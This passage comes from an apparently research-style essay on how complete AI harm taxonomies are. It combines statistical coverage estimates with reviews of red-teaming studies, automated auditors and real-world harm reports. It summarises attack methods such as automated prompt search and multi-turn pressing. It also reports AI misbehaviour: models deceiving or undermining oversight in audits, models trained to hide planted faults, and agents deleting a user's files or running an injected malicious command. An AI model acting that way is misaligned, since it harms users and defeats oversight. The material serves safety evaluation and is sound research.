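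By the same rule, if an event hasn't appeared in n samples, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Small cells therefore leave a wide range of possible failure rates. If a model passes all 667 prompts in a cell, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate for prompts of that sort is about 0.45 per cent. After only 13 passes, the limit is about 21 per cent by the exact formula. Both figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what the cell describes.

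Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, points out that the rule of three applies to a single event chosen in advance. In his example from New Zealand cancer statistics, the 58 new cases among Māori females under 30 in one year included only 37 of the 75 cancer types in the study. For one particular missing type, the rule gives a ceiling of 3/58, or about 5 per cent of cases. To cover all 75 types at once, the usual correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/75, which raises the ceiling to about 13 per cent. That correction requires knowing how many types there are, and the true number is well above 75. Painsky derives another ceiling that does not depend on the number of types. With 58 cases, it is about 9 per cent for every unseen type at once, including types that nobody has named. This suits hazard taxonomies well, since nobody knows how many hazards a complete one would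 contain.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use a related calculation to decide when engineers may stop collecting driving data. They accept that people can always invent another type of scenario, and ask only whether the data lack a type that occurs in real traffic. They model this as the coupon collector's problem, in which someone collects football stickers at random, some rarer than others, and wants to know how many it takes to complete the set. Each recorded stretch of driving corresponds to a sticker, and its scenario type, such as a lane change, corresponds to the player pictured on it.

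The engineers first sort their recordings into types and work out how common each type is. On its own, this would only tell them how long it takes to collect types they already have. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a probability, p_new, and scale the others down so that all the probabilities still add up to one. If p_i is the probability of type i, the average number of samples needed to see every type is

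E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−p_i x))] dx.

The product is the chance that every type has turned up after about x samples, so the integral adds up the chance, at each stage, that at least one type is still missing. Engineers want better odds than an average provides, so Hauer and colleagues simulate the collection many times and find the sample size S at which, for example, 99 per cent of the simulated collections are complete. Engineers can stop once they have more than S recordings and have met no new type.

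In one example, 50,000 recordings of motorway driving contain 45 types. If p_new is 1 in 10,000, the number of recordings needed, S, is 46,561, so the engineers have enough. If p_new is 1 in 100,000, S rises to 512,982 and they have about a tenth of what they need. The number of known types makes little difference. With p_new at 1 in 1,000 and a 95 per cent target, S is 2,991 for 15 types and 3,001 for 45 types, and the rule of three gives 3,000 for the imaginary type alone. The rarest type usually determines S. In a fourth distribution, where several known types were rarer than the imaginary one, S was 46,007.

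Hauer and colleagues conclude from the motorway example that, with 99 per cent probability, no further type as common as 1 in 10,000 exists. This is slightly too strong. The calculation shows that such a type, if it existed, would have turned up in 99 collections out of 100, but how likely it is to exist also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. They are careful about other limits. Three of their four distributions are invented, they have no method for choosing p_new, and data from flat country will not reveal scenarios that occur in mountains, however much of it engineers collect. (An engineer can also restrict the car to flat country.)

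Even with a complete catalogue of scenario types, engineers need new tests of each type for each version of a driving system. Hauer and colleagues imagine a test, based on a recorded gap between two cars, which shows that one version changes lanes too close to the car ahead. A second version keeps larger distances and never attempts the manoeuvre, so the same recording doesn't test its lane changes.

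### Estimating the probability of something new

The coupon-collector method requires someone to guess how rare the undiscovered type is. Another method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of event that a sample has not yet shown. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break German ciphers in the Second World War. If a tester has n samples and N1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the estimate is

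missing mass ≈ N1/n.

If a randomly chosen one of the n samples had come last, it would have been new only if no other sample was of the same kind. The chance of that is N1/n, so the next sample should have about the same chance of being new.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example in which the possible kinds are a, b, c and d and the sample is b, c, b. The missing mass is the combined probability of a and d, the two kinds not in the sample. Only c appears exactly once in the three draws, so the estimate is 1/3.

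Testers can apply the method to harmful kinds alone by treating all harmless conversations as one kind. Suppose they read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, find 200 harmful ones, and sort these into kinds, 12 of which appear only once. The chance that the next conversation will be harmful in a way they haven't seen is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. About 12/200, or 6 per cent, of harmful conversations should be of an unseen kind. Testers can make this estimate without listing the missing hazards or knowing how many there are.

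Its accuracy is harder to determine. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the average estimate is off by at most 1/n, and that the mean squared error is about 0.62/n in the worst case. For 10,000 conversations, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, far more than the estimate itself. The error is smaller for most samples. If eight harmful kinds appeared twice in the example, the typical error would be around 0.05 points by their formula. But the error that can be ruled out with confidence is much larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimator to study facts that occur once in training data, quotes a bound that holds for any distribution. With 10,000 samples, it allows an error of about 5 points at 95 per cent confidence.

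### Which samples fit the assumptions

These estimates assume that the samples are independent, that they come from a stable distribution, that people agree on the classes, and that nobody is choosing events to defeat the system. Neither field meets all four assumptions, and red teaming departs from them the most.

Driving data break the assumption of independence because one stretch of road is much like the next. An hour in a traffic jam may yield hundreds of recordings that contain little more information than one. Engineers can reduce the problem by sampling from many cars, places and days. Red teamers are less able to do this because much of their job is following up on what worked. As a result, the estimated missing mass can depend far more on how the work was organised than on the model. Suppose a team writes 1,000 prompts, made up of 50 variations on each of 20 tricks. No trick appears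 only once, so N1 and the estimated missing mass are both zero, although the team has tried only 20 ideas. If a company instead pays only for discoveries that nobody has reported before, every accepted report is the sole example of its kind, and the estimate is 100 per cent.

In *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) describe a similar problem in power grids. Operators may have only a few tens of minutes to simulate more than 100,000 possible faults. An earlier method picked faults at random but favoured those that engineers expected to be dangerous. It usually found a few dangerous faults repeatedly and missed others, and which ones it found depended on somewhat arbitrary engineering choices. Bubeck and colleagues draw faults from several such sources instead of one. For each source, they count the dangerous faults that it has produced once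 and that no other source has produced, divide by the number of draws from it, and add a bonus that is larger for sources with fewer draws. They then draw next from the source with the highest total.

A developer could divide prompts among several red teams or attack programs in this way. Suppose two teams have each written 500 prompts, and one has found 2 harmful kinds exactly once while the other has found 15 exactly once. The estimates are 0.4 and 3 per cent, so the second team should get the next batch. People learn as they work, so they fit the assumptions less well than a program that draws at random. Even a perfect estimate would only cover what these teams are likely to find, and users may do something that none of the teams would think of. The Good–Turing estimator is therefore probably better suited to dividing up the work than to deciding when it is finished. Red-teaming research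 does not seem to have used it much.

Random samples of real use meet the assumptions better, because the conversations come from the population that the developer cares about, and choosing them at random from different users makes them close to independent. But the distribution still changes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that any software update or change in the car's surroundings may invalidate earlier driving experience. Chatbots also change with each version, and users find new purposes for them. An estimate from last month's conversations is evidence about last month's model and users, so developers have to keep sampling.

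Both fields also have trouble agreeing on classes. Hauer and colleagues note that automatic sorting yields more or fewer scenario types depending on how the software measures similarity. The effect could be very large for chatbots. The 200 harmful conversations in the earlier example might all fit into AILuminate's twelve categories with several in each, in which case N1 is zero. Sorted into the 314 categories of AIR 2024, the same conversations could easily include dozens of kinds that appear once. If testers count a residual category as a single kind, two unrelated new hazards in it would look like one familiar hazard, so they have to sort its contents too. Testers also have to recognise a conversation as harmful before they can sort it, and random sampling doesn't help with a harm that they overlook.

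The largest difference between the fields is that chatbots face adversaries. Fog doesn't adapt to a camera's weaknesses, but people look for weaknesses in chatbots, and once somebody publishes a trick that works, thousands of others can copy it. A kind of attack that appeared in one conversation in a million last week may appear in one in a thousand next week. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines the risk of catastrophic behaviour as a probability over one particular distribution of inputs, and notes that users may explore inputs that a red team never considered. A small missing mass is therefore good evidence about ordinary users in the near future, but weak evidence about someone searching for whatever the sample missed.

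### The heavy tail

The estimators also show why some lists may never be finished. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Developers test each car for a billion miles and fix everything they find. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times in the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test produces about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds, so it reveals only 1 per cent of the kinds. After the developers fix those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

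Engineers call the second case a heavy tail, because much of the probability lies in events that are each very rare. The two cars have the same failure rate before any repairs, but their Good–Turing estimates differ greatly. Every kind of surprise in the first car's test would almost certainly occur more than once, so the estimate is zero. In the second car's test, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is that 99 per cent of future surprises will be of a new kind. Developers who count the surprises that have occurred only once can find out fairly early whether finding and fixing failures one by one will work.

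*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a car needs to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation, because developers may not be able to prepare it for enough of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the same argument to SOTIF, the process of turning unknown hazards into known ones. With a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards might cost more than any company could pay, even if all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

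Combinations make the tail of rare scenes heavier. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events is harder to handle because driving scenes vary in so many ways at once. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. The car should stop and later drive on if the pedestrian is leaning on a fixed pole, but if the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Even the simulated traffic of Schallau and colleagues had a long tail. When they counted layers 1, 2 and 4, three quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes that appeared.

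Rare kinds of surprise may matter little unless they are severe. Most of the second car's 100,000 surprises could be harmless, such as braking hard for a plastic bag. Koopman partly agrees. He writes that risk matters more than frequency, and that nobody needs to catch every rare case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable. How much risk remains depends on how many of the surprises are severe. His comparison with lottery odds implies about one death per 97 million miles of ordinary driving. If one surprise in 100 killed somebody, the second car would cause a death every 100 million miles, which is close to that rate. At one in ten, it would be about ten times as dangerous as ordinary driving, and at one in 10,000, the surprises would add little risk.

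Developers can estimate this share without completing the list. The 1,000 surprises in the test act as a random sample of the tail, though they cover only 1 per cent of its kinds. If none of them killed anyone, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 3 deaths per 1,000 surprises, or one per 333 million miles. The heavy tail is therefore less of an obstacle than it first seems, at least for harms of limited size, such as the deaths a single crash can cause. The method works less well when one very rare event could do more damage than all the others combined, because the sample will probably miss that event and the average will then be too low. For a language model, help with a biological weapon could be such an event. A random sample of conversations can put a ceiling on how often a model gives such help, but even one case in a billion may be too many.

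## Experiments on testing with and without a fixed list

Suppose 20 red teams each have a week to attack the same chatbot, ten using AILuminate's twelve categories and ten with no list. Judges who don't know which team produced which results then sort the harmful outputs by kind. If the teams without a list found kinds of harm that the others missed, the list probably narrowed the others' search. Researchers do not seem to have published this exact experiment, but they have run several related ones. What each can detect depends on what the researchers fixed in advance.

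Lists spread from one project to the next. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* built new attack methods on existing datasets and adopted the datasets' definitions of harm along with the prompts. One considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy, an inference that holds only if the taxonomy is complete.

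### Attacking first and labelling afterwards

An early experiment came fairly close to testing without a list. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid 324 people in the United States to talk to a chatbot and make it behave badly. Most were recruited through a website for small online jobs. The workers saw a few example topics but no definition of harm. After each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with and without various safety measures.

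Reviewers later sorted 1,000 of the conversations, all with models of the largest size, by giving each up to two of 20 topic labels. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn up these labels from earlier taxonomies, content-moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the data. But reviewers often chose "other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of labels is unlikely to be comprehensive.

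This design can reveal a missing category because people can try attacks that don't have a label yet. Conversations filed under "other" may point to such a category, but some may be there because they were vague or because a reviewer overlooked a label that fitted. The conversations were also hard to judge. When four people rated how successful each attack had been, their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

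Testing without a list also left gaps. None of the 324 workers asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. A list with a row for cyber attacks would have shown that this category was untested. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they preferred to leave the workers free to be creative. Their own staff had also informally found a successful type of attack that none of the workers had used.

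There were also fewer distinct ideas than attacks. About 50 workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some reused a single template, changing a word or two each time, which is a quick way to earn money when the pay is per task. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open-ended attacks with a taxonomy, which seems right given what their workers missed. But no second group worked from a list, so the experiment can't show how much a list would have helped or how much it would have reduced the workers' creativity.

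The choice of testers also matters. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a public red-teaming exercise designed partly to answer the criticism that in-house teams favour developers' categories of harm over those users might name.

### Starting without a way to recognise failure

Automated red teaming usually depends on a classifier, a program that can already recognise the harm in question. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, point out that this limits the value of red teaming, since a developer who has such a classifier could use it to filter the model's output. They instead sampled a model's output, had people label a varied selection, and trained a classifier on those labels. They then trained an attack program to elicit text that the classifier would count as a failure.

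The main experiment looked for false statements from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. People labelled 20,000 of the model's statements by whether a typical person would know them to be true or false. The researchers had planned to use only those two labels, but many statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", fitted neither. They added a third label, "neither", which 18 per cent of the statements received. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false.

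| Source of the classifier's labels | Statements it called false before the attack | Statements it called false under attack | What the attack elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading GPT-3's own statements (true, false or neither) | 30% | 74% | Political statements of the kind associated with misinformation |
| Existing dataset (true or false) | 61% | 95% | Mostly toxic or violent text that made no factual claim |

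The attack with the ready-made labels failed despite its better percentages, because its program had learned to produce text that the classifier labelled false but that made no claim. The other program found a subject that barely appeared in its labelled data. None of the statements people had marked false mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Democrats.

The two classifiers differed in where their examples came from as well as in the extra label, and another test suggests that the label alone was not enough. When Casper and colleagues had ChatGPT label the same statements as true, false or neither, the attack failed much as it had with the ready-made dataset. Human judgement of this particular model's output seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of labels. The evidence that the attack succeeded with human labels is also fairly weak, since it rests on the researchers'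 reading of examples, many of them garbled.

A smaller experiment elicited toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an older model. The share of toxic output rose from under 1 per cent to an average of 31 per cent. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human labellers, so the experiment could not reveal new kinds of harm. In both experiments, the attack program needed a reward for variety. Without one, the program aimed at GPT-3 wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

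This method can reveal missing categories within a broad type of failure that the team already has in mind. The researchers knew they were looking for falsehoods, but not what the falsehoods would be about. They leave to future work the harder case, where a team has no prior notion of what failure looks like. Someone still has to read the samples and recognise harmful replies, which is difficult when the harm is a user gradually losing touch with friends.

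### A finer list applied to an older dataset

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to solve the problem with a longer list. Their method, HARM, starts from eight broad risks, which they divided with help from GPT-4 into 2,255 short descriptions of harmful behaviour or subject matter. They then generated 128,766 test questions, spread as evenly as possible over the descriptions.

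To see what the extra detail added, they relabelled all 148 self-harm prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset with 14 harm categories, using their own descriptions. They matched keywords and checked the results by hand. Most of the prompts fell under a few descriptions, especially suicide. Emotional harm, which in their taxonomy includes self-loathing and extreme isolation, was nearly absent. This imbalance would not show up under BeaverTails' own list, which has a single "self-harm" category with plenty of prompts.

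The comparison identifies untested categories, but it does not show whether models handle those hazards worse, because the relabelling compared prompts rather than model responses. A model that responds well to someone in danger of suicide may also respond well to someone who feels worthless.

The unevenness is partly due to the finer list. HARM has about 90 descriptions under self-harm, so even a perfectly even spread of 148 prompts would give each fewer than two on average. Some descriptions overlap, such as "suicide" and "suicide attempts", and self-sabotage appears twice. Others are debatable, such as extreme sports without safety measures, since AILuminate deliberately allows replies that encourage extreme sports. An empty row in HARM may therefore reflect a real gap, a duplicate or a disagreement about what counts as harm.

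A hazard that neither GPT-4 nor the researchers identified would also be missing from HARM, and the relabelling could not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their taxonomy may not include every malicious intention. They also drew on open-ended work, using questions from the Ganguli dataset as examples for generating new ones and its conversations to train a program to keep pressing a chatbot after the opening question.

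The researchers had that program pursue 2,000 of the questions for five rounds with each of six openly available models. Four of the models became less safe with every round, and the other two became less safe at first and then recovered somewhat. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed the decline, no matter how many descriptions of self-harm it included. The safety scores came from another language model, whose judgments matched human preferences in 72.5 per cent of cases on a standard test.

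### Searching inside a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that combine a risk category with an attack style. It uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step, the software picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, the model under test replies, and a third model judges whether the reply is worse than the one the cell's current prompt produced. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one.

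After 2,000 steps, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 per cent drew them from two less guarded models. These figures are averages over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge. Two simpler searches did worse on Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other improved prompts only within their own cells. Evidently, an attack developed for one category was often a good starting point for another.

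Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat on 1,200 of these prompts, each paired with a safe refusal. On 300 prompts held back from training, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the rate reached 39 per cent. Both tests used the same categories and styles. A developer who only reran prompts from the old searches would have thought the problem nearly solved. Practitioners in *Organization Matters* describe a similar effect in companies, where defence teams who know the categories in advance strengthen the system against them, so red teamers using those categories find less.

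This kind of search is good at finding missing combinations, but it can't find a missing category because the researchers fix both sides of the grid beforehand. Any experiment that reports success by category has the same limit, since every failure goes into a category that existed at the start. GPT-4 judged the replies as safe or unsafe in general, so an unlisted harm could count as a success, but it would appear in the grid under the risk its cell already had.

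Engineers who search for driving failures in a simulator face the same limit. For a lane change, they might give the search program ranges for the gap, speed and tyre grip and have it look for values that lead to a crash. The program may well find a dangerous combination that no engineer would have chosen by hand. But if it can't vary the angle of the sun, every test takes place in the same light. The simulator that Schallau and colleagues used has no roadworks, so no search in it can find a failure at roadworks.

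Unlike a driving simulator, which can register a collision by itself, a chatbot search needs a judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues used their method to search for prompts that elicit help with cyber attacks, the automated judge counted every result as malicious, but human experts agreed in only 80 to 94 per cent of cases. However, a model that rewrites prompts can change more than a few numbers. It may add a profession, a family quarrel or a foreign setting that nobody listed on either side of the grid, though somebody would have to read the prompts to notice.

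### Recent tests within fixed categories

The two largest recent experiments both keep the hazard list fixed and vary the tests within it. Galisai and colleagues published theirs in April 2026, using 7,047 test items and models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When they changed the style of AILuminate prompts, the models gave unsafe replies far more often.

The increase appeared across the hazard categories, not just in one. Among the rewritten prompts, those about election advice had the highest rate of unsafe replies, at 69 per cent, followed by those about nonviolent crimes, at 66 per cent. Results varied much more between companies than between categories. Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to about 17 per cent of the rewritten prompts, 14 percentage points more than for the originals. For Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, the increase was 72.5 points.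 A model that responds safely to the original prompts in a category may therefore be anything from fairly safe to very unsafe on the rewritten ones.

Style may not explain the whole increase. Each rewritten prompt also asked the model to carry out an analytical task on the text, and nobody can separate the two effects without a version that changed only the style or only the task. The conclusion for someone checking a list is much the same, because the test exposes a missing combination either way. It can't expose a missing category, and Galisai and colleagues say that they did not set out to find new harms.

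*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) gave the models more freedom. The researchers set the subcategory of harm, but the models chose the topics and scenarios. The study collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models, sorted under 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Most harm benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output, whereas this one records what the model writes.

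Models with similar averages could have very different weaknesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more harmful, Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 for helping people break other models' safeguards but only 0.35 for copyright. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising language. Outputs also varied within each category, and a language model grouped them into 131 themes. This grouping, which resembles the sorting by Ganguli and colleagues, can reveal kinds of harm that the 57 subcategories don't name, but only if those harms fall within one of the subcategories.

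Some of the variety came from the set-up, because the software stopped models from repeating a topic and steered them away from earlier outputs. Ma and colleagues also report that more capable models produce more varied and more harmful content. The evidence is reasonable for variety (a correlation of 0.55) but weak for harmfulness, where the correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance. Only nine of the 23 models ran on all 57 subcategories. The main experiment used 15, one for each category, and left the other 42 on the researchers' own list untested.

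The list probably keeps out new hazards because it was compiled from categories that came up repeatedly in safety standards, company policies and earlier benchmarks. A hazard that appeared in only one source would likely be left out. The list has no category for loss of control or for emotional dependence on a chatbot, and 80,000 more outputs under the same categories would not add one.

### Automated auditors

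Software that audits models over long conversations looks more like the open-ended half of the experiment imagined at the start. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a widely used example. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the transcript. In tests of 14 leading models, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and whistleblowing. None of AILuminate's twelve categories is about such behaviour, so such an audit can expose gaps in a hazard taxonomy. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

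But Petri also starts from a list. Researchers supply "seed instructions" that describe what they want to investigate, 111 of them in those first tests, and the judge scores each conversation on a set of chosen dimensions. The auditor has much more freedom in how it investigates than in what it investigates. People then read the transcripts that the judge ranks as most worrying. They might notice an unlisted harm, but only if the conversation also scored badly on one of the chosen dimensions.

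The list can also shrink in use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seeds in Petri 2.0, removed 32 that didn't suit the experiment, and sampled 50 of the remaining 149 to save money. That was reasonable for a study meant to make audits more realistic, but a developer who did the same in a safety test would leave most of the seeds untested.

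Giving the auditor more resources doesn't reliably help. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested Petri with a collection of program code and with transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour. In some cases the code led the auditor to elicit less of the behaviour it was looking for, and the transcripts brought no convincing benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teaming in general is similarly sensitive, since the team's members, instructions, available tools and number of rounds can all change which risks it covers. It warns that failing to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low.

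To test whether an auditor can find a fault it was not told about, researchers need a model whose hidden fault they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user, and is trained not to admit it when asked. An auditing program then tries to identify the behaviour, using whichever tools the researchers give it. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a good result on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

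The 14 behaviours are themselves a list, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. Still, researchers could use these models to measure the effect of a missing category directly. They could give some auditors a list that omits the planted behaviour and others no list, then count how often each group finds it.

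## What deployed use shows that the lists miss

Researchers can look for gaps in the published lists without planting faults in a chatbot. When millions of people use one, some run into harms that no tester thought of, and a few describe them in public. Researchers can collect and sort these accounts, then check whether each kind of harm is on the lists.

### A taxonomy built from Reddit posts

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted to derive categories from the posts rather than from earlier taxonomies, so they had a language model draw them up.

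Rowe and colleagues began with the 1,000 forums that had the highest share of posts about harm from AI. The model read every post from these forums and kept about 575,000 that described harm or real distress about it. It summarised each one and extracted short phrases for what had gone wrong, such as "API token leaks". This gave 1.6 million phrases, which the model merged in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained. It then sorted the 20,000 phrases that applied to the most posts into a taxonomy with 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Computing for the whole project cost about $3,500, so a developer could afford to repeat it often.

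Much of this taxonomy is milder than anything in a safety test. The model labelled 45 per cent of the posts "user frustration", which includes complaints about subscription prices and slow replies. It labelled 16 per cent as AI errors and 14 per cent as psychological distress. A post could have several labels, and someone who reports a serious harm is often frustrated as well.

Two of the researchers then compared their taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is drawn from published frameworks. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three: environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. It only partly covered the subdomain on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm because it includes cyberattacks but not weapons.

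Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that they found on Reddit but not in the MIT list: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, training on people's data without their consent, extra work for staff when employers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The first two look more like finer divisions of existing categories than missing ones, because the paper's table matches them to MIT subdomains on job quality and on the devaluing of human work. Grief is a better example of a missing category, since the table matches it to no MIT subdomain. The table also has no match for anxiety about AI, which has nearly five times as many posts as grief.

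About 8,500 posts, or 1.5 per cent, concern the loss of a companion or a change in its personality. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good after a brief return. Smaller peaks followed changes at Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some users wrote as if a friend had died, while others said they did not want an AI friend and only missed the old model's tone. AILuminate could not test for this harm even with a thirteenth category, because the company causes the grief by switching the model off and no reply contains it.

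The posts about privacy show a similar problem. AILuminate has one privacy category, while the Reddit taxonomy has four subcategories: leaks of personal data, leaks of business secrets, training without consent, and surveillance. One writer described seeing a junior developer paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot to fix a database query. The data had left the company before the chatbot replied, so even a safe reply would not have helped the customers.

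Other posts describe hazards that some lists name but chatbot benchmarks don't test. In one, an AI agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away from the computer. In another, a coding agent hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which let a hacker into the user's machine. Posts about such failures increased steeply in early 2026, as companies released products that can operate a computer. AILuminate's safety test gives the model no tools, so neither failure could occur in it.

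### What the filter lost

The taxonomy can only include harms from posts that the model kept in the first step. Rowe and colleagues checked this filter on 100 posts, 50 that it had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Precision, the share of kept posts that were about harm from AI, was 0.70, so 15 of the 50 kept posts did not belong. Recall, the share of harm posts that the filter kept, was 0.97, so the filter had wrongly rejected one of the other 50.

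Recall was probably lower for the full collection, because there the filter rejected nine times as many posts as it kept. If it was wrong about one in 50 of those 5.2 million rejected posts, it lost about 104,000 posts about harm. It correctly kept about 0.70 × 575,000 ≈ 402,000, so recall for the whole collection would be

402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.79.

One error in 50 is also a very rough estimate. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 per cent, and at 10 per cent the filter would have missed more harm posts than it kept. Unfamiliar harms are probably the easiest for it to miss.

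The low precision matters less for finding new categories, since a reader can discard irrelevant posts, but it makes the counts unreliable. About 170,000 posts were kept by mistake, and only 21,629 ended up under "other". Most of the rest must have gone into named categories, perhaps as everyday complaints under user frustration.

The researchers also made rare harms easier to miss when they cut the list from 43,000 phrases to the 20,000 most common. They later looked for posts on the MIT topics that their taxonomy lacked and found some, but too few to form a category. A harm that only three people reported would probably have disappeared in the same way, however serious it was. A taxonomy built this way therefore covers common harms well but is a poor guide to the rare, severe harms that worry regulators most.

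Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public. Over 70 per cent of the posts describe harm to the person writing. People seldom post about harms spread thinly across society, and Rowe and colleagues point out that such harms are hard to trace to a particular AI product.

The method's main appeal is its speed. Users began posting about lost companions within days of each change, whereas experts may take months or years to revise a taxonomy. But the researchers analyzed 18 months of data in retrospect, when the protests over GPT-4o were already well known. They have not yet shown that they could identify a new category in its first week, when it might consist of a few dozen unusual posts.

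### When annotators rarely choose "other"

A month earlier, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) had found that a fairly short list covered nearly all the issues recorded in a sample of real conversations. The paper describes a browser extension that warns people when a chatbot's reply looks risky. The extension uses 14 categories, such as overconfidence, flattery, and relying on the chatbot for medical or legal advice. To check the list, three people each labelled the same 100 conversations from two public collections. They recorded 111 issues and labelled only four of them (3.6 per cent) "other".

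This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the common problems in ordinary conversations, but much weaker evidence that it covers rare ones. All three people read the same conversations, so the sample is 100 conversations rather than 300, and the four "other" labels could have come from as few as two of them. Even if the 111 labels had been independent, the true rate of "other" labels could plausibly be between 1 and 9 per cent.

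By the rule of three, a kind of harm that appears in none of 100 conversations could still occur in up to 3 per cent of all conversations. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would be absent from about 99 in 100 such samples. The 3.6 per cent is the share of observed issues that had no name on the list, so it does not estimate the missing mass, which concerns kinds of harm that never appeared in the sample.

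The annotators may also have put unusual harms into familiar categories. When the researchers tested their warning system on a different set of 100 conversations, an independent annotator chose exactly the same categories as the reference labels only 45 per cent of the time. With that much disagreement, an annotator who sees a new kind of harm may well label it "overconfidence". The reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming experiment often used "other", perhaps because people who are trying to produce harm get stranger results than ordinary users do.

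Elangovan and colleagues also tried the extension for two weeks with 45 paid participants in the United States. A language model examined 6,674 chatbot replies and found issues, mostly minor, in 2,908 of them. It labelled 1.4 per cent of the issues "other", which is about 40 or more, since each flagged reply had at least one issue. Reading those cases would be a better way to find missing categories than quoting the percentage.

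Even in this larger sample of more than 1,000 conversations, only one was mainly about mental health. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how chatbots harm people in a mental health crisis, although the Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory for this with over 5,000 posts.

The two studies also cover different harms. Elangovan and colleagues excluded harms that nobody can establish from a single conversation, such as lost jobs and environmental damage. Grief over a discontinued companion would rarely appear in their sample either, because it begins when the conversations end. Their low rate of "other" is therefore compatible with the new categories from Reddit.

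### Model cards and incident databases

Developers publish their own accounts of risk in model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template's text unchanged. The remaining cards mentioned 37,401 risks, many copied from one card to another.

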